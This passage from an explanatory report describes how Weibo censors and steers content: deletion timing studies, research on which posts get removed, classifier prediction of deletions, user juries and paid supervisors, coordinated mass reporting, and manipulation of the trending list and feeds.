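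The censored posts most often disappeared five to ten minutes after publication. Weibo deleted nearly 30% within half an hour and more than 90% within a day, though a few stayed up for a month or more. Users were publishing about 70,000 posts a minute at the time. Zhu and colleagues calculated that if one person could read 50 posts a minute, Weibo would need 1,400 people reading at once, or 4,200 over three shifts. They used this calculation to argue that Weibo must rely heavily on automation, not to estimate its actual staff.

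They also found signs that when moderators caught a post, they searched backwards from it to find related ones. When Weibo censored several reposts of the same message, the deletion times had a standard deviation of under five minutes in more than 82% of cases. Moderators apparently searched for newly forbidden phrases too. Between 3:25 and 3:30 on the morning of 27 July, Weibo removed 44 posts containing the words "37 people", apparently a reference to deaths in that month's Beijing rainstorms. The posts came from different users, were two to five days old and had no common source.

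How soon Weibo began deleting large numbers of posts depended on the subject. It took about 49 minutes for posts about the 37 deaths, but 22 days for a story about corpse-processing plants in Dalian. The fast cases were mostly subjects the wider public was also discussing. Weibo may have assigned more staff to them, or more readers may have reported the posts. Weibo also deleted new posts faster when the user had already had many deleted, which could mean that it kept a watch list. During the study, Weibo closed more than 300 of the accounts the researchers were following.

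The timings are 14 years old, and the software and the rules have changed since then. The table shows which steps have direct evidence from Weibo and which ones observers infer from other companies.

| Step | Evidence from Weibo | Evidence from other platforms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keyword check on upload | Test posts by Zhu and colleagues, 2012 | Search engines, chat apps and forums |
| Image matching | No detailed account | WeChat by 2017; Douyin manual, 2022 |
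| Scoring by classifier or language model | Law reports AI moderation but gives no design | Baidu's products |
| Human review | 2022 manual and a former moderator | Up to four levels at Douyin |
| Delay, or visibility only to the author | Test posts, 2012 | Limited visibility for low-risk posts, in the documents Xiao reports |
| Deletion of a post and its reposts | Measured in 2012 | Deletions measured on blogs and forums |
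| Account penalty | More than 300 closures in the 2012 study | Risk scores in Baidu's system |

### Protest and criticism

The speed of deletion shows how much effort a platform puts into censorship, but not which posts it targets. The best-known study of what gets removed is *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2013). The researchers collected posts from 1,382 Chinese blog and forum sites in the first half of 2011 and returned repeatedly to see which posts had disappeared. They left out microblogs such as Weibo because the posts were so short.

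The researchers chose 85 topics, including the artist Ai Weiwei and a popular video game, and took a random sample of 127,283 posts. Censors removed about 13% of the sample. The researchers then found 87 surges in discussion, identified the event that caused each one, and compared the share of posts removed during the surge with the share removed at other times. The share rose by an average of 27 percentage points during surges about events with "collective action potential", but fell by one point during surges about government policy and by four points during surges about other news.

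An event counted as having collective action potential if it involved an offline protest or crowd, concerned someone who had organised protests before, or stirred up the kind of nationalist feeling that had previously led to protests. Whether a post supported or criticised the state made no measurable difference to its chance of removal. For three events with this potential, including protests in Inner Mongolia, censors removed about 80% of both supportive and critical posts. For policy subjects such as the one-child policy, they removed about 10% of both.

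Censors removed some posts that didn't call for any action, though people often summarise this result as "China censors calls to protest but not criticism". One removed post praised the government's housing policy and condemned a man who had bombed government buildings in Fuzhou. Censors also heavily censored a false rumour that iodised salt protected people against radiation, which had caused a rush to the shops. They left up a post that accused the entire government of Yulin, a city in Shaanxi, of greed and immorality. Pornography and criticism of the censors were exceptions, since censors removed both at a high rate all the time. By this account, the post about the villa would be fairly safe from removal until people gathered outside the gate.

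Researchers who only observe published posts can't see what filters blocked before publication. For *Reverse-engineering Censorship in China*, King, Pan and Roberts (2014) therefore ran an experiment on 100 sites, including Weibo and two other microblogs. Between April and July 2013, their team wrote 1,200 different posts about current events, some supporting the government and some criticising it, and randomly assigned them to accounts. Posts about protests and similar events were between 20 and 40 percentage points more likely to be censored than posts about other subjects. Whether a post supported or criticised the government again made almost no difference.

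The automated filters were much less precise. Two-thirds of the sites held back at least some posts for review. Of all the posts the team submitted, 40% were held, and 63% of those never appeared, which is about a quarter of the total. The filters were only slightly better than chance at picking out posts about protests, and they held slightly more posts that supported the government than posts that criticised it. The researchers attributed this to keyword matching, because a post praising an anti-corruption campaign uses much the same words as a post complaining about corruption. Human censors made the more precise choices afterwards. Government-run sites held back more posts than private ones, so the average for all 100 sites may overstate how many posts Weibo held back.

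The team also set up its own forum in China and asked the software supplier how to censor it. The supplier's staff recommended two or three censors for every 50,000 users. The software let a site owner filter by keyword, user, internet address or time of day, which helps explain why researchers who studied different sites had found different filters.

The two studies are strong evidence that censors in 2011 and 2013 gave priority to removing posts about events that could bring people together. They are weaker evidence that the state was willing to tolerate criticism. Miller presents evidence that Weibo disobeyed some directives because it wanted to keep users interested, so a surviving post may reflect the company's wishes and not the state's. A 2021 study by Gallagher and Miller, cited by Batke and Edelson, found that when platforms report users to the authorities, the author's influence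 and the number of reposts count for more than the topic. That study concerned reporting, not deletion, but it suggests a limit to the experiment. The researchers posted from accounts they had created, so the results may not apply to the same criticism from someone with a million followers.

The experiment also ended on 4 July 2013, five weeks before Lu Wei summoned the big Vs. The 2022 Weibo manual explicitly bans criticism of the Party and Xi, and Xiao's account doesn't mention any test of whether the criticism could lead to a protest. In September 2025 a live microphone caught Xi and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. According to Law, discussion of the exchange rose sharply on Chinese platforms before censors suppressed it. The exchange was unlikely to cause a protest, but it embarrassed Xi. A local official's villa is a much safer subject than anything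 about Xi, and the studies from 2011 and 2013 are poor evidence that people can safely criticise him today.

### Predicting deletions from the text

If a post's wording largely determines whether it is deleted, a classifier trained on past deletions should be able to predict new ones. Ze, Hu and Prodani (2025) tried this in *A Classification System Approach in Predicting Chinese Censorship*, using Weibo posts that WeiboScope collected in 2012. Their random sample contained 274,356 posts, of which 9,755 (3.6%) were marked "permission denied".

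The researchers compared six models. Four used the share of each word's appearances that were in censored posts. The other two also took word order into account, using transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. One was trained only on the Weibo posts, and the other started from BERT, an older language model already trained on general Chinese text.

| Model | Macro-F1 | AUC |
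| --- | --- | --- |
| Single most suspicious word | 0.567 | 0.773 |
| Eight most suspicious words | 0.596 | 0.781 |
| Combined weight of all words | 0.586 | 0.823 |
| Similarity to a post made only of censored words | 0.744 | 0.806 |
| Transformer trained from scratch | 0.754 | 0.893 |
| BERT with further training on Weibo posts | 0.733 | 0.941 |

AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen censored post a higher score than a randomly chosen uncensored one. Guessing would give 0.5, so BERT's 0.941 is good. F1 combines the share of censored posts that the model finds with the share of posts it flags that were actually censored. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for censored and uncensored posts.

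BERT is weaker on censored posts than its average F1 of 0.733 suggests. Uncensored posts are easy to get right because they make up more than 96% of the sample, and their F1 can't be higher than 1. The F1 for censored posts must therefore be at least 0.47, and it is probably close to 0.5. A model would score 0.5 if it found half of the censored posts and was wrong about half of the posts it flagged. Such a model can rank posts well but still be unreliable at classifying individual posts.

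Ze and colleagues suspect that the scores stopped improving because censorship also depends on things outside the text, such as when and where someone posts. This fits the evidence that Weibo treated popular subjects and repeat offenders differently. Their test was also easier than a real moderator's job. They divided the posts at random, so a model could be trained on some posts about a scandal and tested on others about the same one. The results therefore don't show how well it would handle posts about new events.

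### Why accurate software still needs reviewers

Even a much better classifier produces many false alarms when prohibited posts are rare. Suppose a platform receives 100 million posts a day, of which 0.1% are prohibited. If its software catches 95% of the prohibited posts and wrongly flags 1% of the permitted ones, it flags 95,000 prohibited posts and 999,000 permitted ones each day.

- There are 100,000 prohibited posts. The software catches 95,000 and misses 5,000.
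- There are 99.9 million permitted posts. The software wrongly flags 999,000.
- The total is 1,094,000 flags, of which 95,000, or 8.7%, are correct.

If the platform deleted everything its software flagged, it would remove more than ten harmless posts for every prohibited one. Raising the threshold for flagging would let through more prohibited posts, which the regulator punishes. The platform can avoid both problems by having people review the flagged posts. If each reviewer checked 10,000 posts a day, about 110 reviewers could check all the flagged posts, while reading all 100 million posts would take 10,000 reviewers.

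A language model could reduce the work further. Running a large one on every post would be expensive, but the platform could use it only on the 1,094,000 posts that the cheaper software had flagged. If it cleared nine out of ten false alarms and kept every prohibited post flagged, reviewers would have 194,900 posts to check, nearly half of them prohibited, and 20 people could do it. The 5,000 prohibited posts that the first check missed would stay online unless someone reported them or a later search found them.

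### The authoritarian data problem

A classifier needs examples of what it is supposed to find, and repression makes them scarcer. Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator, calls this the "authoritarian data problem", a term he takes from academic research. People who fear punishment either don't write critical posts or write them in coded language. With fewer plain examples to train on, the platform's software gets worse at distinguishing dissent from harmless talk.

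Deletion need not add much to this problem, because a platform can keep a copy of whatever it removes. The "permission denied" reply suggested that Weibo's database still held the posts it had censored in 2012. Each deleted post can therefore serve as a labelled example for the next classifier. The company has no such examples of posts that people never wrote or of coded posts that its staff didn't recognise.

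Companies can try to fill the gap with posts from X or Facebook, where Chinese speakers criticise the government more freely. But their slang and allusions differ from those on Weibo, and Law reports that in simulations the extra data didn't make up for the bias. Companies can also assemble examples themselves. The instructions the ABC obtained contain collections of text, pictures and video about Tiananmen. The ABC understands that reviewers are using these collections to train AI tools.

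Language models reduce the problem because they don't have to learn every forbidden allusion from labelled Weibo posts. A model that has learned about the Tank Man from ordinary text can connect him with a picture of a banana facing four apples on 3 June, even if it has never seen that picture. It can also infer the meaning from replies, which is fairly easy if several people answer a photograph of fruit with candles and the number 64, a common shorthand for 4 June. Baidu still leaves satire and coded speech to human reviewers, but current models can explain many jokes that a keyword filter would have missed in 2012.

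They can only do this if the necessary knowledge was in their training data, and Chinese rules restrict that data. Ryan and colleagues describe a national standard for generative AI services under which providers should exclude any source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "undesirable". A model trained on almost nothing about Tiananmen will be bad at spotting references to it, so the rules that keep chatbots from discussing a subject could also make it harder for moderation software to recognise it. A platform might avoid this by using a less restricted model internally, since the standard applies to generative services and not to moderation tools.

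New symbols are even harder for models to detect. People protested against China's strict COVID-19 measures by holding up blank sheets of paper. Before the protests, no model could have inferred from a photograph of a blank sheet that the authorities would object to it. But once someone at the platform understood the symbol, they could have told a language model to look for it in a single written instruction.

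Hiring data don't yet show how many reviewers AI will replace. An Open Technology Fund report cited by Batke and Edelson counted more than 1.7 million advertisements for censorship-related jobs between 2015 and 2022, and found no evidence that better text and image analysis had much effect on recruitment. That period ended before language models came into wide use. The 2025 advertisements show that companies were still hiring, but a sample of 100 can't show whether they were hiring fewer people than before. Ryan and colleagues expect AI to remove most of the remaining need for human reviewers. That seems plausible for work such as decoding puns, but less likely for deciding whether to leave up an accusation against a county official, because the decision may depend on information that isn't in the post, such as an instruction issued that day or how the regulator will react.

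## User reports and user juries

Weibo also relies on its users, because its software and reviewers miss some prohibited posts and are poorly suited to settling disputes between strangers. Users who have verified their identity can report a post. In 2012 Weibo set up what its designers called a "Weibo court", in which users judged some of the reports.

### A case at the Community Management Center

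The Community Management Center is the part of Weibo that handles users' reports and publishes many of the results on its own website. DigiChina has translated its first rules, which took effect on 28 May 2012. Suppose the dispute over the villa had happened that summer, and the land bureau chief had reported the woman's post as false. The case would have gone through these steps:

1. **Report.** Weibo had to accept a report of false information if other users had directly reposted the post more than 100 times, or if more than ten people had reported it. In a personal dispute, such as one about insults or privacy, normally only the person affected could complain.
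2. **First check.** Staff decided clear cases themselves and followed precedent where they had one. They sent only the remaining cases to a panel of users.
3. **Evidence and reply.** Staff opened a web page for the case, put a notice on the post saying that someone had reported it, and invited both sides to submit evidence. The woman would have had three hours to defend herself. In a personal dispute she would have had 48.
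4. **Vote.** A computer picked the panel at random. Nine members of an expert committee, which included academics and journalists, judged false information within 24 hours. Panels of 21 ordinary users judged personal disputes within 72 hours. The side with more votes won, provided that at least five experts or 11 ordinary users had voted. If three panels failed to reach a decision, the accused went free.
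5. **Verdict and penalty.** Weibo published the result and carried it out. For a false post with more than 1,000 direct reposts, it labelled the post, barred the author from posting or gaining followers for 15 days, and took away 10 of her credit points. Users could have up to 100 points, and Weibo put a "low credit" label on anyone with fewer than 60.
6. **Appeal.** The 2012 rules don't describe appeals, but expert panels did hear them. Zhao and Hu (2025), in *Unveiling Strategic Governance and User Dynamics in Weibo's Community-driven Content Moderation System*, found that only 1.4% of 25,489 appeals succeeded.

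Ordinary jurors had to be adults with accounts more than 180 days old, more than 100 posts and more than 50 followers. According to DigiChina's *Sina Weibo Community Committee System (Trial)* (2012), they couldn't come from the same province as the accused, and they had to abstain if they were connected to either side. Weibo promised to obey their decisions.

### What users may not judge

The 2012 rules let ordinary users judge five kinds of dispute: invasion of privacy, personal attacks, impersonation, plagiarism and harassment. Experts judged false information. Staff alone judged "harmful information", which covered spam, pornography and "sensitive" political content, such as posts that violated the basic principles of the constitution, damaged the honour of the state or incited illegal demonstrations. Users could report such posts but couldn't vote on them, and the rules left these cases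 out of the public files.

Rumours could fall into either category. False posts went to the experts, but a rumour that disturbed "social order" was harmful information. Staff could therefore have treated the accusation about the villa as either. If they had treated it as harmful information, they could have deleted the woman's post at once, without giving her a chance to reply or publishing a verdict.

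### Eleven million published cases

Zhao and Hu collected every case they could find on the Center's website from 2012 to 2021, about 11 million. More than 4.18 million users had filed reports. Spam advertisements made up 57% of the cases, verbal abuse 31%, and misinformation 2%.

Weibo never answered 56% of the reports. Almost all of these were about spam, which it may have dealt with in another way. Staff upheld or rejected most of the rest without a jury. Juries received only 2.3% of the cases over the whole period, but about 12% from 2012 to 2014, when the original system was running.

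Once Weibo had accepted a report, the accused almost always lost:

| Kind of case | Jury verdicts | Accused won, staff verdict | Accused won, jury verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verbal abuse | 167,242 | 0.23% | 2.70% |
| Harassment | 86,015 | 2.84% | 7.40% |
| Plagiarism | 5,028 | 4.01% | 7.26% |
| Misinformation | 315 | 0.10% | 9.84% |

The juries look more lenient than the staff, but they were supposed to get the less obvious cases, which may explain the difference. In Zhao and Hu's regression, by contrast, juries were more favourable to the complainant than staff were in most categories. But the regression appears to count a dismissed report as a defeat for the complainant, and only staff could dismiss reports.

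Staff dismissed about 83% of the misinformation reports they reviewed, often on vague grounds such as "ineligibility". They nearly always upheld the reports they accepted, and the penalties were heavier than for verbal abuse. About half of the users who lost credit points for misinformation lost ten, whereas most people punished for verbal abuse lost only one. Zhao and Hu think Weibo avoided ruling on disputed facts about public affairs unless an official source had already settled them. If they are right, Weibo would have avoided ruling against the woman with the photograph until the county government issued a denial.

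The published cases can't show how Weibo handles political content. Zhao and Hu ran the reported posts through Baidu's commercial moderation software, which found little that was politically sensitive. Presumably Weibo had removed such posts earlier or kept those cases off the website. They also couldn't confirm that Weibo had published all of its other cases. A count of verdicts doesn't show whether users behaved better afterwards.

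*The Effects and Non-Effects of Social Sanctions from User Jury-Based Content Moderation* tries to measure how jury votes affect the behavior of accused users. Because jurors were chosen at random, the study could compare users who had done much the same thing but faced stricter or more lenient panels. After harsher votes, the accused used far fewer offensive terms, but only briefly. Women showed no such change, which the study links to the fact that most of their jurors were men.

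### How much the jurors decided

By the end of 2021, 76,131 people had served as jurors. They cast 84.5% of their votes for the complainant. Over time, they put less effort into explaining their votes. The most common reason, "Decide.", appears more than 1.2 million times, and during 2013 a growing number of jurors entered only a space or a punctuation mark.

Only about 6% of jury cases were close, with a margin of 20% of the votes or less. Zhao and Hu were puzzled that Weibo sent easy cases to juries, since this saved its staff little work. They found that 2.3% of cases with one complainant went to a jury, compared with 37.8% of those with more than three. They suggest that Weibo used the votes to show public support for decisions that might otherwise have caused resentment. The figures fit that explanation, but the 2012 rules provide a simpler one for some cases. Under those rules, outsiders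 could complain about a personal dispute only if it had attracted wide attention or the victim had no account.

The jury system no longer operates in its original form. The expert committee stopped judging misinformation in October 2014, without an announcement, and Zhao and Hu treat the whole system as suspended from that year. They suspect this was connected to tighter internet regulation but have no direct evidence. Weibo revived the committees in early 2021 but gave them less independence. Ordinary users, sometimes hundreds in one case, vote on disputes again, but the experts only give advice. Members must accept "unified management and instructions" from Weibo. Most new cases no longer appear on the original website.

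For *Boundaries of Speech in the Community's Eye*, Wang, Zhou and Chen (2025) collected 8,654 posts that members of the revived Community Council had voted on. They call the arrangement "surrogate censorship" and consider it an open question whether the votes regulate speech legitimately or effectively.

### Supervisors with monthly targets

On 25 September 2017 the CAC fined Weibo, Tencent and Baidu for failing to remove illegal content, according to Fortune's *China's Weibo Will Reward Censors With Free Apple iPhones* (2017). Two days later, while its juries were suspended, Weibo advertised for 1,000 users to serve as "Weibo supervisors" and report pornographic, illegal and harmful posts. According to the advertisement, which China Media Project translated, the scheme was under the leadership of the CAC's Beijing office.

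Weibo doesn't employ supervisors, but it does reward them. Sixth Tone, a state-owned English-language magazine, reported that they initially had to file at least 200 valid reports a month to earn 200 yuan in online credits. The first 776 recruits reported about 1.3 million pornographic items in November 2017, according to Quartz's *China's social media giants Tencent, Toutiao, Weibo want their users to help out with censorship*.

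By 2021 supervisors had to file at least 500 reports a month, 90% of which Weibo had to accept as justified. Global Voices' *Chinese netizens identify the Weibo supervisor system as a source of arbitrary censorship* (2021) gives figures from Weibo's report for July 2021. The 840 active supervisors filed an average of 4,472 reports each, or about 144 a day, and the most productive one received 5,000 yuan. Their reports accounted for 3.74 million of the 7.7 million pornographic and illegal posts that Weibo deleted after complaints. Weibo also removed 244,000 "harmful political" posts after complaints, but the figures don't show how many of these were reported by supervisors.

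The 90% rule discourages baseless reports, but it rewards supervisors for predicting what Weibo will delete, whether or not the deletion is fair. Someone who files 144 reports a day can't investigate many of them. In August 2021 a supervisor named Ji Haoyang boasted that he had reported a woman for lying about her mother's death after a COVID-19 vaccination, and that the police had detained her. The woman posted the death certificate. Ji apologised for misidentifying her but insisted that his report was justified. Weibo dismissed him, closed his account and said that supervisors had no power to see personal data or suspend anyone.

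The case also showed users how little they could find out. One blogger with a paid Weibo membership complained that the platform had been hiding his posts since June and that customer service hadn't resolved the problem. After reading about the quotas, he blamed a supervisor. He may have been wrong, but he had no case file to show him who had accused him or why.

How Weibo chooses its supervisors is also unclear. *Who Can Be the Weibo Supervisor?*, a 2022 conference paper, found that about 72% of successful applicants were men, and that men who had joined Weibo early were more likely to be chosen. The paper's abstract gives inconsistent sample sizes, so the percentage is only a rough guide.

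### Notes attached to posts

In 2023 Weibo began a trial of "side notes", which let selected users correct a post without removing it. Sixth Tone's *Weibo Rolls Out Community Notes to Combat Misinformation* (2023) compares them with Community Notes on X, where users write corrections and rate one another's. Weibo gave its users much less control. Government and media accounts could label a post as a rumour, while verified companies and some influencers could add information or reply to posts relevant to them. Weibo's staff reviewed every note and showed only one per post. Weibo removed a note if the post's author supplied evidence that the post was accurate.

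A note leaves the original claim visible, so readers can judge both sides. But if the county government labelled the villa story a rumour, it would be correcting an accusation against itself. The woman could get the note removed only by persuading Weibo that her evidence was good enough.

*How Do Users Get Involved?* (2025), a doctoral thesis at City University of Hong Kong, examines ordinary reporting, supervisors and annotations. It finds that long-standing users are especially active, and that gender, age and social networks affect who takes part. Some users imitate the official annotation tags to support the platform's censorship, while others object to the secretive selection of supervisors. The thesis calls all three mechanisms "participatory censorship", largely as a recommendation. It argues that user participation could make regulation more transparent and more trusted if Weibo opened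 up its procedures.

### Reporting opponents together

Fan clubs also organise mass reporting of posts that criticise a celebrity. In these "anti-smear" campaigns, a coordinating account collects links to the posts, tells fans how to report them, and asks them to confirm that they have done so. Zhao and Chen (2023), in *Let's report our rivals*, studied 230 such accounts and interviewed seven participants. They estimate that in the busiest months the campaigns may have produced more than 70 million reports and led to the suspension of millions of posts. They estimated suspensions by checking whether a sample of the links still worked, so the figure includes some posts that disappeared for other reasons. Posts targeted by more participants were more likely to disappear.

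Zhao and Hu found far less coordination in the Center's published cases, where 928 users repeatedly reported the same targets as one another and together filed about 14,000 reports. The two results may be compatible, because the published cases cover only part of Weibo's moderation and fan campaigns may mostly go through channels that don't produce a public file. Zhao and Hu also identified 22,014 frequent reporters who repeatedly reported the same few accounts, and suspected many of them of pursuing feuds. Some may instead have been victims of persistent harassment, who would also have reported the same accounts again and again.

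Local officials use this method too. *How Do Toothless Tigers Bite?* (Zhang, Xu and Liu, 2024) describes three months of fieldwork in 2022 at a county-level internet regulator in eastern China. Unlike the provincial and national offices, the regulator had no authority to order platforms to remove posts. So its seven employees and about 90 people on loan from other offices posed as ordinary users and reported posts together from their personal accounts. In one week they targeted 301 posts on various platforms, and 286 came down. The posts usually didn't threaten the state. Once, the city's publicity department demanded action because people were making fun of the new mayor's clothes.

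The county in the villa case could do the same. Weibo's records would then show dozens of apparently independent citizens objecting to the woman's post, and she could not know that they worked for the government she had criticised. Platforms give less weight to reports from accounts that report too often without good reason, but this is a weak defence against a large group.

### Fair procedure or recruited censors

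The case for user participation is strongest for the original juries. A user accused of an insult could read the complaint, answer it and see how strangers had voted, and a deadlock counted in the user's favour. A keyword filter offers none of this. The juries also limited the effect of organised complaints, because ten reports could get a post examined but couldn't decide the verdict. These protections were real even if most jurors sided with the complainant, since many of the reported posts probably were insulting.

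But the protections never applied to political content, and Weibo later put more effort into recruiting people to find prohibited posts than into letting them judge disputes. Wang and Tan call this kind of decentralised control, which platforms enable and users carry out, "participatory censorship". Participants don't have to agree with the censors. The Conversation's *Online fan communities in China carry out their own form of self-censorship* describes fans who borrowed official phrases such as "foster a good cyber environment" to get back at people who had insulted a favourite actor.

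Reporting posts may change what people think of censorship. In *Participatory Censorship in Authoritarian Regimes*, Yang (2025) found in a survey in China that more than half of respondents had reported online content, and that those who had were more supportive of state censorship. Supporters of censorship might simply be more likely to report posts, so Yang also ran an experiment with simulated social media pages. Participants encouraged to report posts expressed significantly more support for the censorship apparatus. The experiment doesn't show how long the effect lasts, but the effect gives the authorities a reason to value user reports even when their own software would have caught the post.

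## How the trending list, feeds and AI summaries steer attention

Weibo can keep most people from hearing of the post about the villa without deleting it, by holding the topic off the trending list and ranking the post low in feeds and search results. The woman can still see her post, so she may conclude that nobody was interested. Outsiders find demotion harder to detect than deletion, because they would need to know how many people would otherwise have seen the post.

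### The published rules of the trending list

On 23 August 2021, after users had accused Weibo of selling places on the list, the company explained how it ranks topics. Its software recalculates each topic's "hotness" once a minute. Cui and Kertész (2022), in *Competition for popularity and interventions on a Chinese microblogging site*, give the formula:

H = (S + D + R) × I

S is the number of searches, D the number of posts and reposts, R the number of reads, and I the interaction rate on the topic's search results page. Suppose the villa attracts 100,000 searches, 5,000 posts and 895,000 reads, with an interaction rate of 4%. Its score is 1,000,000 × 0.04, or 40,000. A film trailer with twice the traffic but an interaction rate of 1% scores 20,000, so a topic that people argue about can outrank one with more traffic.

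Nobody outside Weibo can use this formula to check a ranking, because the company didn't say what period it covers or how it filters out fake activity. *Attention dynamics on the Chinese social media Sina Weibo* (Cui and Kertész, 2020) reports an earlier description in which the index also considered the quality of the accounts doing the searching, but the formula has no term for that.

The rules also allow exceptions to the calculated ranking. *Weibo Denies Top 50 List Is Commercially Manipulated* (Zhang, 2021) reports that official news outlets take priority in public emergencies, and that a single star or major negative news story may occupy only one place on the list. Weibo also stops the spread of topics that government agencies or authoritative media have declared to be rumours. *"Born in Rome" or "Sleeping Beauty"* (Cui and Kertész, 2022) adds that Weibo admitted to promoting "positive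 content" and to intervening against duplicate topics and content that provokes severe conflict. The villa story could therefore lose its place because the county had denied it, or because a moderator thought the argument had become too heated.

It is unclear how strictly Weibo enforces its limit of one topic per story. In *From "Pure Love Warrior" to Political Victim*, Koetse (2026) counted at least 242 trending hashtags in one week about a scandal involving Nvidia founder Jensen Huang. If all of them had appeared on Weibo's list one at a time, each could have lasted only about 42 minutes on average.

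Some places on the list don't depend on the formula. Until 2021, labelled advertisements could take the third and sixth ranks. They now appear without a number just below those ranks or the ones next to them, so the list can have 52 entries. Weibo often uses a place at the very top for "positive energy", the official term for uplifting content. Chiu and Shen describe a version of this from early 2018 in *Microblogging site Weibo reveals big changes after government rebuke*, when a state media article called "Rural Revitalization in the New Era" appeared above the actual ranking.

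Places on the trending list have also been traded unofficially. In 2018 Weibo named celebrities who had allegedly bought their way up the list, as Koetse reported in *Why Weibo and Chinese Celebrities Are Put into the Naughty Corner*. 吴锋 and 王博 (2025), two Chinese media researchers, want platforms to mark paid places clearly and publish the prices, and want the state to license trending lists. They worry that hidden deals divide society and undermine the principle that the Party controls the media.

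### Signs of intervention in the rankings

Cui and Kertész recorded the trending list every five minutes from May to September 2020, removed the advertisements, and looked for patterns that users were unlikely to have produced. The clearest pattern was that almost no new topics entered between midnight and about 7 a.m., although people were still posting. The gap averaged 7.18 hours and began and ended abruptly. An automatic ranking would have slowed gradually, so Cui and Kertész suspect that staff controlled what entered the list and stopped work overnight.

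They also counted how many different topics appeared at each rank. Neighbouring ranks should have similar counts, but they dropped sharply at ranks 8, 16, 28 and 33. A few topics had stayed at those ranks for a long time while others moved around them.

To see what could cause this, the researchers simulated a list drawn from 500 topics, adding a point to one random topic's score at each step. The counts formed a smooth curve. They then added an "anchor" at one rank, so that a topic could displace the one there only by beating it by an extra margin. The simulated list now had the same kind of dip as the real one. Anchoring would explain the pattern, whereas a paid network of accounts would find it hard to hold a topic at exactly rank 28.

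International topics, mostly about politics, were over-represented among those that stayed at ranks 8, 28 and 33 for more than two hours. It isn't clear whether Weibo was promoting or suppressing them, because holding a topic at rank 28 promotes it if it would have fallen to 45 but suppresses it if it would have risen to 3.

Some topics also disappeared suspiciously. Normally, a topic slides down the list and drops off the bottom as people lose interest. But one group of topics climbed from a low rank to a higher one and then vanished, all within an hour. Others vanished directly from rank 33, most of them about international politics, such as Britain's suspension of its extradition treaty with Hong Kong. These cases are consistent with removal by hand, but Weibo may have been merging duplicates. The researchers didn't estimate how many topics Weibo removed, and their data predate the rules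 Weibo published in 2021.

A topic's lifespan alone is weak evidence of intervention. *Unveiling the making of trending topics on a digital platform* (2025) followed 2,386 topics from January 2022 and found that their semantic and textual features also affected how long they lasted. Not every intervention calms discussion. Cui and Kertész cite a 2021 study, *Promote diligently and censor politely*, which found that Weibo's editors also used the trending list to encourage controversy because it attracted users.

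### Penalties in 2018, 2020 and 2025

The regulator has punished Weibo over the list for different reasons. Hong Kong Free Press (2018) reported that in January 2018 Beijing's internet regulator accused the company of allowing "content of wrong public opinion orientation, obscenity, low taste and ethnic discrimination". Weibo closed the trending list for a week, and the state media article was at the top when the list returned.

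In June 2020 the CAC punished Weibo for removing content. It suspended the trending list for a week from 10 June and told its Beijing office to fine the company. Sixth Tone (2020) reported that the CAC linked the penalty to a case involving a person surnamed Jiang but gave no details. According to Zhang, Weibo had removed content about an alleged affair of Jiang Fan, a senior executive at Alibaba, which owned shares in Weibo. The authorities expect Weibo to keep some stories off the list, but they evidently object when it does so to benefit a shareholder.

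On 20 September 2025 the CAC announced action against Weibo for giving celebrity gossip and trivial content prominent places on its trending list. NDTV's *China Extends Social Media Sanctions To Include Weibo, Kuaishou* lists the measures as a summons, an order to correct the problem by a deadline, a warning and "strict sanctions against those responsible". The CAC's list didn't include a fine, although one newspaper headlined Reuters' report *China fines Kuaishou, Weibo over content violations* (2025). Deep News' *Cyberspace Regulators Take Legal Action Against Weibo Platform for Disrupting Online Ecosystem* (2025) cites as the legal basis the 2020 content provisions, which class celebrity gossip as undesirable and bar it from trending lists.

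Weibo accepted the criticism and set up a task force. Luo and Li (2025), in *Platforms punished for lack of oversight*, report that Weibo promised to upgrade its algorithms and highlight topics of public value instead of celebrity trivia. The CAC didn't accuse Weibo of faking the gossip's popularity, so a list could break the rules by accurately showing what people were searching for.

The CAC had already penalised the lifestyle platform Xiaohongshu on 11 September. It acted against Kuaishou on the same day as Weibo, and against the news app Toutiao three days later. It also began a two-month campaign against content that stirs up hostility or pessimism. Global Voices' *China's Cyberspace Administration is suppressing 'pessimistic and negative sentiments' online* (2025) notes that the campaign covered hashtags, comments and trending topics as well as posts. Within a week, platforms had banned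 four influencers with tens of millions of followers each.

### Feeds, search results and comments

A feed usually ranks posts by a score that predicts how likely the user is to read, like or repost them. The operator can multiply that score by a penalty. If the villa post scores 0.08 and Weibo applies a penalty of 0.1, the post ranks as if it scored 0.008, and hundreds of posts with lower original scores may now appear above it. These numbers are invented, since Weibo doesn't publish its scores or penalties.

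China's 2022 algorithm provisions require platforms to promote "mainstream values". According to Fortune (2024), on 24 November 2024 the CAC gave companies three months to fix algorithms that trap users in "information cocoons", where they see only what they already like. In January 2025 Weibo announced that it would explain why each of the top 50 topics was on the trending list, though this would not show why other topics were left off. tech360.tv's *China's Weibo Enhances Algorithms to Uphold 'Public Values' Amid Regulatory Pressure* (2025) reports that Weibo had also adjusted the list's algorithm to reinforce its "correct value orientation".

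Popular content on Weibo is less varied than it looks. In *平台「熱趨同」*, 徐翔 and 孫天怡 (2023) grouped 7.87 million posts by similarity and found that the more popular a group was, the more it resembled the others. Ranking could cause this by rewarding familiar material, but users could also cause it by copying posts that did well.

Search can hide posts too. By November 2014 Weibo had stopped telling users when it censored their search results and instead said it had found nothing, according to Citizen Lab's *Tracing the Path of a Censored Weibo Post* (2014). Searches for Xi Jinping had long returned only sanitised results. Citizen Lab's *Missing Links* (2023) found more than 60,000 separate rules for censoring searches on the platforms it tested in China.

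Accounts have some of the same power over the comments under their own posts. Weibo normally puts popular comments first, so an early joke at an official's expense can become the first thing readers see below a statement. An account can prevent this by closing comments or turning on "selected comments", which shows the public only the comments it has approved. If the county turned on selected comments under its statement about the villa, readers might see six people thanking it for its prompt action and none of the 3,000 who asked where the money came from. The county would not need an order from the CAC to do this, although the CAC's 2018 microblog rules require platforms to have a system for managing comments.

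Officials who leave comments open may not get a friendly response. 吕行 and 杜莉华 (2024) studied the trending hashtags of 2023 and the competition for top comments beneath them. They found that grand narratives and emotional appeals could have a "rebellious effect", turning the discussion against the intended message.

### Summaries more cheerful than the posts

Weibo now uses AI to describe public opinion to its users as well as to sort it, and introduced AI-written summaries of trending topics in 2024. *2025年微博热点趋势报告* (2026), a report from 中国人民大学新闻与社会发展研究中心, a research centre at Renmin University, lists AI's effect on how people produce and consume hot topics first among its ten trends of 2025.

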